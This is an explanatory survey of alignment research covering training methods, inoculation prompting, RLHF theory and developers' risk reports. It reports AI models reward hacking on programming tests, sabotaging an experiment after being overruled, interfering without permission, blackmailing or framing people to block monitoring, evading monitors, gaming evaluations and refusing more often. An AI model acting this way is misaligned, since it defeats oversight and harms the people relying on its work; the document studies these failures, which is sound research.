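Averaging the scores by credence can let a theory that developers consider unlikely decide the outcome. Suppose they give 90% credence to a theory that scores the slow route 1 point higher and 10% to a theory that scores the fast route 100 points higher. The average favours the fast route by 10 to 0.9. Nothing establishes that a point means the same in both theories, and dividing the second theory's scores by 1,000 would reverse the result.

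Ecoffet and Lehman therefore had the theories vote. In one method, each theory gets votes in proportion to its credence, and training determines how it allocates them across decisions. In the other, the algorithm rescales each theory's scores so that they vary by the same amount, then averages them, weighted by credence. Rescaling allows compromise. If a theory with 60% credence scores three options at 1, 0.9 and 0, and a theory with 40% credence scores them at 0, 0.9 and 1, the middle option wins with an average of 0.9, against 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the third.

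Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents with both methods in simple grid versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent must decide whether to harm one person to save several. The methods met different requirements, and neither met all those they thought desirable, much as no voting rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. Developers would still have to choose how much credence to give each ethical theory and write each theory as a set of scores. Scoring is especially hard for a theory that forbids an act whatever the consequences, since an absolute prohibition has no finite scale to adjust.

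## Which training methods have improved behaviour, and how far does it carry over?

Developers cannot write a constraint for every situation a language model will encounter, so they train it on examples of good conduct and rely on it to act well in situations the examples do not cover. Some training methods have carried good conduct over to new situations much better than others.

### Rewarding honesty, fairness and openness to correction

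The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can improve conduct broadly comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines fifteen desirable traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or business, along with criteria for grading the answers. For truthfulness, an answer might earn credit for correcting an unsupported medical claim in a health conversation, or for separating measurements from assumptions in a scientific one.

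These conversations made up 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. A baseline model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power, but only on the ordinary data.

On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.61 and the baseline 0.41. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

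In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks designed to elicit cheating, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is best, so it still cheated a lot. A measure of general misalignment improved by too little to rule out chance. Another model, whose 5% left out health and science, still improved on health tests, so shared subject matter can't explain the gains.

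The most informative control used the same conversations but changed the reward. If a user asks the health assistant to confirm that herbal tea can replace blood-pressure tablets, a grader that scores helpfulness and obedience might rate the confirmation higher, while one that scores truthfulness would rate a correction higher. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following on the same 5% of conversations, none of ten representative benchmarks improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward.

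The trained model also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chat. When the researchers compared only cases where both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

A model might also score well because it had learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 benchmarks draw on real user traffic, and the trained model did better on 14 of them, which makes this explanation less likely. But the average gain on those sixteen was 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37. The difference may arise because the model behaves better when it suspects a test, or because real prompts leave less room for improvement. We also cannot tell from the scores whether the model has better aims or is seeking reward.

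### Whether the gains survive pressure

The researchers next tried to undo the improvement with a prompt that told the models to give misleading medical guidance. It lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trained model's from 0.46 to 0.34. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful guidance, so the trained model had not simply become harder to instruct.

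They also fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without prior reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

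The trained model still learned to give worse medical advice, but much less of the damage spread to its other behaviour. This comparison is weaker than the others because the first model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long reinforcement learning run might make a model harder to change.

The researchers suggest that the training strengthens broad tendencies, such as honesty, that affect results on many different tests. The direct evidence for such tendencies is modest. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between scores on different alignment tests was only 0.107, although this was more than chance would produce. The researchers don't claim that their fifteen traits cover all good values, and they call for tests with other models, stronger attacks and longer fine-tuning.

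### Giving permission to cheat

Beneficial-trait training adds good rewards to the mixture. Inoculation prompting is meant to change what a model learns from flawed rewards without changing the rewards themselves. During training, developers state in the prompt that a shortcut is acceptable, then remove that statement before release.

Permitting a shortcut can make a model behave better, as a small calculation shows. In this example, the model cheats with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = a on ordinary prompts and z = a + b on prompts that permit cheating. At first a is −4, so the model cheats on 2% of ordinary prompts. If training rewards cheating on ordinary prompts until the rate reaches 98%, a rises to 4, and the model cheats just as often after release.

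Now suppose every training prompt permits cheating, and b starts at 4. The model cheats half the time at first, so z has to rise by only 4 to reach the same 98%. The policy gradient is the same for a and b, so each rises by 2. Once the developers remove the permission, z is −2 and the model cheats 12% of the time. If the model had ignored the permission at first, with b = 0, it would end up cheating on half of ordinary prompts. The method therefore works best when the permission causes most of the cheating before training begins, because training then raises a by less.

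The same reasoning applies to dishonesty in general. A model that cheats against its instructions may do so through a willingness to deceive or disobey, which the reward then strengthens, whereas a model that has permission to cheat is only following instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes giving permission as moving the trigger for the bad behaviour outside the prompts a model normally receives.

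MacDiarmid and colleagues tried the method in the 2025 experiment where cheating on programming tests had led to other misconduct. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, prompts that allowed cheating greatly reduced the other misconduct, while prompts that strictly forbade cheating led to the most misconduct. Anthropic already used the method in training Claude, as an extra safeguard against cheating that its checks had missed.

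Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed outcomes. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their models, but Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clear benefit in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and described the available cheats in the prompt. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt, with or without permission. Those trained without permission to cheat also became more willing to frame a colleague or use blackmail to block a monitoring system, while those trained with permission showed about the same overall misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny cite earlier evidence that the exact wording of the permission matters, which may explain some of the difference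 between the studies.

The method can also suppress cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated in nearly every training task when the prompt contained an extra line inviting them to, and almost never after it was removed. But inviting models to cheat can make them learn to cheat faster, and it does not make the reward favour real solutions.

Hu, Ward and colleagues introduced a method called GRAFT in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, published on Anthropic's research blog in October 2026. GRAFT adds a small set of removable parameters to the model and uses a monitor to look for cheating. When the monitor flags an attempt, the resulting update changes only the removable parameters, which the developers delete after training.

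GRAFT also prevented some cheats that the monitor missed, whereas a penalty can teach a model to evade the monitor. A plausible reason is that detected and undetected cheats share much of the same processing, so deleting the parameters that support detected cheats also weakens undetected ones. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so they do not show whether the separation would hold in a large model with subtler ways to cheat.

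### Teaching principles and reasons

Developers have also tried to teach models why some conduct is better. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, was an early attempt. A model criticised and revised its own answers using a written list of principles. The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on an AI's judgements based on those principles. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite follow-up work from 2023 in which one general principle, to do what is best for humanity, partly replaced a list of specific rules.

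In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained models to reason through a written safety specification before answering, an approach called deliberative alignment. It improved behaviour in safety scenarios unlike the training examples, but such results concern only behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) on models that deliberately underperformed or pursued other goals while appearing aligned.

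In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison between teaching a model reasons and teaching it actions. They wanted to reduce misconduct in fictional dilemmas where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The obvious remedy was to train it on similar dilemmas in which an assistant resisted temptation.

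They also tried a set of conversations called "difficult advice", in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. These conversations differ considerably from the test because the assistant makes no decision of its own and uses no tools.

| Training data | Size, in tokens | Misconduct on the test |
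|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

Training on the first set of dilemmas removed only about a third of the misconduct, even though the assistant in them always behaved correctly. To get better reasoning, the researchers gave the assistant instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules while it wrote its answers, then removed those instructions before training. The model's private reasoning was switched off, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in the answer.

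For the difficult advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without that rewrite, misconduct was 19%, so discussing ethical dilemmas achieved little on its own.

The two kinds of training differed most on other tests. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, while the difficult-advice model did best overall in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had reached a blackmail rate near zero through training on similar dilemmas, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

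Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that used tasks aimed at preventing harm. Training aimed only at capability would have been a harder test of whether the improvement lasts.

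### When the improvement does not carry over

In December 2026, seven months after that study, Anthropic's interpretability team was more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the measurements in *Teaching Claude Why*, because a method can carry over from giving advice to resisting blackmail and still fail in a long hacking exercise.

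Something like this seems to have happened. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic had applied their techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. These models included Opus 4.7, which still carried out one of the break-ins described earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins disclosed by then partly to motivated reasoning. Teaching a model good reasons may not help much if it can convince itself that they do not apply.

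New simulations have also revealed failures that the original blackmail test would miss. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models 20 times each in a fictional research project whose leader had overruled the model's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs. No Claude model did so, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 runs and told the team, and Opus 4.7 did the same in two. Most of the other companies' models also interfered openly, so Anthropic's training may not explain why Claude disclosed its actions. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking models.

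Training on documents that describe good behaviour can fail too. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could replace the permission to cheat in an inoculation prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents or the permission, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs of the other models.

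A second experiment used 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. This time, learning to cheat made the model's ethical answers more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, with far less training on documents than a developer might devote to a constitution. Still, their result shows that a model can convincingly express a belief that doesn't govern what it learns next.

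They also report that OpenAI researchers found similar limits in March 2026. Training on documents about aligned AI improved scores in situations close to the documents, but the effect often disappeared in more realistic tests or after training for reasoning. This conflicts with the lasting gains that Kutasov and colleagues measured, though the difference in later training may partly explain why.

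### Whether the data or the algorithm does the work

The successful methods use examples or rewards that concern a general trait or reason and cover varied situations. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools, which Kutasov and colleagues consider the main reason the models misbehaved as agents. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chats, behaviour on the agent tests improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

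Improvements can also carry over beyond the tests used to develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, these problems had public benchmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that nobody yet knows how to measure.

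Most of the evidence suggests that the data and the reward matter more than the choice of algorithm. OpenAI's control experiment used the same conversations with a different reward, and the gains disappeared. Jose and Stastny used GRPO throughout, and a short addition to the prompt determined whether cheating spread. Kutasov and colleagues used the same dilemmas for supervised fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, and reported similar effects from both.

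None of these experiments compared PPO, GRPO and other algorithms on identical data and rewards, so they do not show that the algorithm is irrelevant. GRAFT changes the algorithm itself by altering which parameters an update can reach, and it reduced cheating in small models. But it still needs a monitor to identify some of the cheating, and that requires judging which shortcuts are wrong.

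## What can be proved about a trained model's behaviour?

A proof can cover situations that no experiment has tested, as long as its assumptions hold there. Some theorems have no bearing on ethics. For example, the convergence theorem for PPO holds for any reward within fixed limits, including a harmful one. To prove that a trained model will behave well, researchers have to assume something about how the feedback relates to the true reward, and the available results differ mainly in how strong that assumption is.

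| Assumption about the feedback | What follows |
|---|---|
| Training uses the true reward itself | The shortfall shrinks as training prompts accumulate |
| On some questions, raters favour the better answer only slightly | Some shortfall is unavoidable when ratings are few |
| On some questions, raters may favour the worse answer | More ratings may not help |
| Nothing links people's choices to their values | Any reward fits the evidence |

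### Training on the true reward

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, compare a policy trained on n prompts with the best possible policy, scoring both by the KL-penalised objective over the whole population of prompts. They prove that, with high probability, the trained policy's shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√n, apart from a factor that grows with log n. Using a hundred times more prompts therefore lowers this upper bound roughly tenfold.

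Despite the title, n counts prompts, not human comparisons. The analysis leaves out the reward model and assumes that training has access to the true reward for answers to each prompt. The theorem therefore covers error from having too few prompts, but not errors made by raters or reward models.

It also needs two substantial conditions. The true reward must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer. The training prompts must also cover the relevant features well enough that the part of a new answer's features they miss shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

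The gradient shows why coverage matters. If θ* holds the true weights and θ the weights the policy has learned, the gradient of the training objective is

V(θ* − θ)

where V is a matrix that records how the features vary among the policy's answers to each training prompt. If a feature never varies, the gradient for its weight is zero whether the weight is right or wrong.

Suppose that recommending emergency care has a true weight of 2 when a user describes symptoms such as chest pain. The developers train the health assistant only on everyday questions, and none of the answers recommend emergency care, so the learned weight stays at its starting value of 0. If the reference model recommends emergency care half the time on a chest-pain question, the best policy with β = 1 would recommend it 88% of the time. The trained policy still recommends it only 50% of the time, a shortfall of 0.43 on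 the objective. If 5% of questions after release are emergencies like this one, they add 0.022 to the average shortfall, no matter how many everyday prompts the developers use in training.

| Training prompts | Shortfall from covered features | Shortfall from emergencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

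The first hundredfold increase in data cuts the total by a factor of almost four, but the second cuts it by a factor of only 1.4. The table leaves out the logarithmic factor. Including it would make the leading term of the proved bound fall by a factor of about six, instead of ten, between 1,000 and 100,000 prompts.

A reward that isn't linear has a similar effect. Suppose a joke is worth +1 in a conversation about diet and −1 in one about a cancer diagnosis, and the two are equally common. If the only relevant feature is whether the answer contains a joke, the best single weight is 0, so a policy that starts out joking half the time will keep doing so in both. Adding a feature for jokes about serious illness would solve the problem, but the designers would have to think of it.

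The 1/√n rate also makes the result look easier to apply to realistic training than it is. If the algorithm computes the exact gradient over all n prompts at each step, the proof guarantees that rate after about n² training steps. If it uses one randomly chosen prompt per step, the proof requires about n⁴ steps, which is a trillion for 1,000 prompts. Simulations with 24 and 32 features matched the predicted rate, but the researchers didn't test language models or analyse PPO.

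Li and colleagues warn that if people's preferences are not linear, developers who rely on the bound in safety-critical work could underestimate errors. They add that a stable algorithm will reproduce any social bias in its training data. The bound also applies to an average, so a shortfall of 0.001 could mean a loss of 0.001 on every question or a loss of 1 on one question in a thousand.

### Two worlds that look alike

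Real training has to rely on raters who can't judge every answer. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses what a learner can achieve when feedback is poor on some questions and the learner doesn't know which ones.

Suppose some of the assistant's questions ask whether two drugs are safe to take together, and raters can barely judge the answers. In the first of two imagined worlds, the cautious answer to these hard questions is right. In the second, the reassuring answer is right. The true rewards for all other questions are identical in both worlds. Three quantities determine how difficult it is to tell which world is real:

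- α is the share of questions that are hard, say 1%.
- ε is how far the ratings on hard questions differ from a coin toss. If raters prefer the better answer 55% of the time, ε is 0.05.
- γ is the average value lost, over all questions, by following the policy that suits the other world. If a wrong answer to a hard question costs 1, γ is 0.01.

For any learner that collects at most n ratings, the expected shortfall in the worse of the two worlds is at least

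(γ/4) exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε)

κ is the KL divergence between the two worlds' ratings on one hard question, and is about 8ε² for small ε. It measures how much evidence such a rating provides on average. Because questions arrive at random, n ratings include at most nα hard ones on average, so the total evidence is at most nακ. By a standard inequality, any method of telling the worlds apart has an average error rate of at least ¼ exp(−nακ), and each error causes a loss of γ.

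In the example, κ is about 0.02. With 1,000 ratings, only about ten concern hard questions, and the unavoidable shortfall is about 20% of γ. With 10,000 ratings it is 3.4% of γ, and with 100,000 it is practically zero. The paper's bound therefore vanishes as ratings accumulate, despite the subtitle "Why the Gap Always Wins".

What helps most is knowing which questions are hard. Gaikwad proves that a perfect detector, which he calls a calibration oracle, lets a learner reduce the shortfall to any target η by taking a majority vote over

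T = log(γ/η) / (2ε²)

ratings of hard questions. To bring the shortfall down to 1% of γ, the assistant's developers would need 921 such ratings. They would have to look through about 92,000 questions to find them, but raters would need to judge only the 921.

The ratings on the other questions are coin tosses in this model. A majority vote over all 92,000 ratings would therefore identify the right world only about 62% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a vote over only the 921 ratings on hard questions. If the detector caught only half of the hard questions, the developers would have to look through twice as many questions. Gaikwad suggests flagging questions on which two separately trained preference models disagree. This method could miss a misconception that both models learned from the raters.

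The detector works only if the feedback is weak but honest, meaning that raters slightly favour the truly better answer in both worlds. The paper's proofs assume this, but its definition has raters favouring the better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Taken literally, the definition makes the ratings identical in both worlds. If raters favour the cautious answer 55% of the time whether or not caution is right, the learner can't use their ratings to tell which world is real. In the worst case, it can then do no better than toss a coin, which loses γ/2 however many ratings it collects.

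When the raters are misled, developers need information from outside the ratings, such as patients' later outcomes or expert checks of some hard questions. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, for example, lay readers rated inaccurate medical answers about as valid as doctors' answers. In the model, that corresponds to an ε close to zero, where the bound hardly shrinks.

### Values and mistakes

Even perfect knowledge of what people do would not be enough to determine what they value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that a learner already knows a person's whole policy and can predict every action. The learner tries to split the policy into a reward, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns that reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

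A user who replaces blood-pressure tablets with herbal tea could fit any of these descriptions:

| What the user values | How the user chooses | What would serve the user |
|---|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure | Sensibly, apart from a false belief about tea | Explaining the risk |
| Drinking tea instead of taking tablets | Always picks the most valued option | Helping with the switch |
| Taking tablets instead of drinking tea | Always picks the least valued option | Preventing the switch |
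| Neither | By fixed habit | Nothing in particular |

Watching the user in more situations doesn't show which description is correct, because each one can be extended to fit whatever the user does next. The proof is that for any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is, so every reward is compatible with the behaviour. Asking the user has the same problem, because an answer is more behaviour, and interpreting it requires an assumption about when people know and report what they want.

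Scientists usually prefer the simplest of many competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and a planner, and they find that this preference favours unrealistic explanations. Given the policy, it takes very little extra code to add "the person values whatever they do, and does what they value most". A realistic account has to specify each bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

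The proof that some absurd explanations are among the simplest assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports with evidence such as the fact that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

Getting this wrong could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that, if the true reward could be anything, every policy risks at least half the greatest possible loss. Suppose the assistant must recommend tea or tablets, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Always recommending tablets could score 2 less than the right choice, while choosing at random scores 1 less on average, whichever is right.

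They propose adding normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonably rational behaviour. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. RLHF also relies on such an assumption. The Bradley–Terry model treats raters as rational apart from random noise, so if they consistently choose flattering answers by mistake, it treats those choices as evidence that they value flattery.

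### Whether good behaviour remains possible

These theorems show that, without suitable assumptions, we can't be certain a model will behave ethically, though it may still do so. In the two-world example, an assistant that always gave the cautious answer would be perfect in the first world. The theorem shows only that no learner with few ratings can be sure of doing well in both worlds. Likewise, an assistant that explains the risk of herbal tea may be giving the user the right help, even though no one could prove this from the user's behaviour alone.

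Some of the worst cases are closer to practice than others. Developers can dismiss the idea that people always choose what they value least, but they do have to decide whether a user who rewards flattery wants it or is making a mistake. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o shows that the wrong answer can affect millions of people. The theorem on unhackable rewards does not establish how likely its worst case is.

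The high-confidence acceptance tests described earlier give a weaker guarantee, but one that requires no assumptions about how training works. They limit the chance of accepting a bad policy, though they are better at ruling out common harms than rare ones. To be 95% confident that a model takes a catastrophic action in fewer than one task in a million, testers would need to run about three million representative tasks without a single failure.

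In their survey *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) say that the theory of language models is still young and lags behind the models' practical success. They list mathematical bounds on safety guarantees among the field's open challenges.

### What developers rely on instead of proof

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with misalignment resembles a proof in its layout, with numbered claims that support a conclusion. Among them are these:

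- The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal.
- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown is very unlikely.
- Catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, is likely to be mitigated.

These claims are judgements of probability, not steps in a proof. Four arguments support the claim about pervasive misalignment, and each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and alignment test results.

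Four moderate arguments add up to a strong one only if they are sufficiently independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument divides those odds by three. If the arguments are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to about 1.2%. If they all rest on the same mistake, such as trusting the behaviour of models that recognise when they are being tested, they count as one argument and the probability falls only to 25%. Anthropic lists undetected awareness of evaluations among the limitations of its argument, as well as possible sudden changes in capabilities or tendencies as models grow. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report from a cybersecurity perspective, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

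In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged that Anthropic's report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

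An argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe would hold even if training had given it bad aims, so it is not evidence that reinforcement learning produced good behaviour. The argument also has to be made again for every more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

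METR had much more non-public data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety while companies make few claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.
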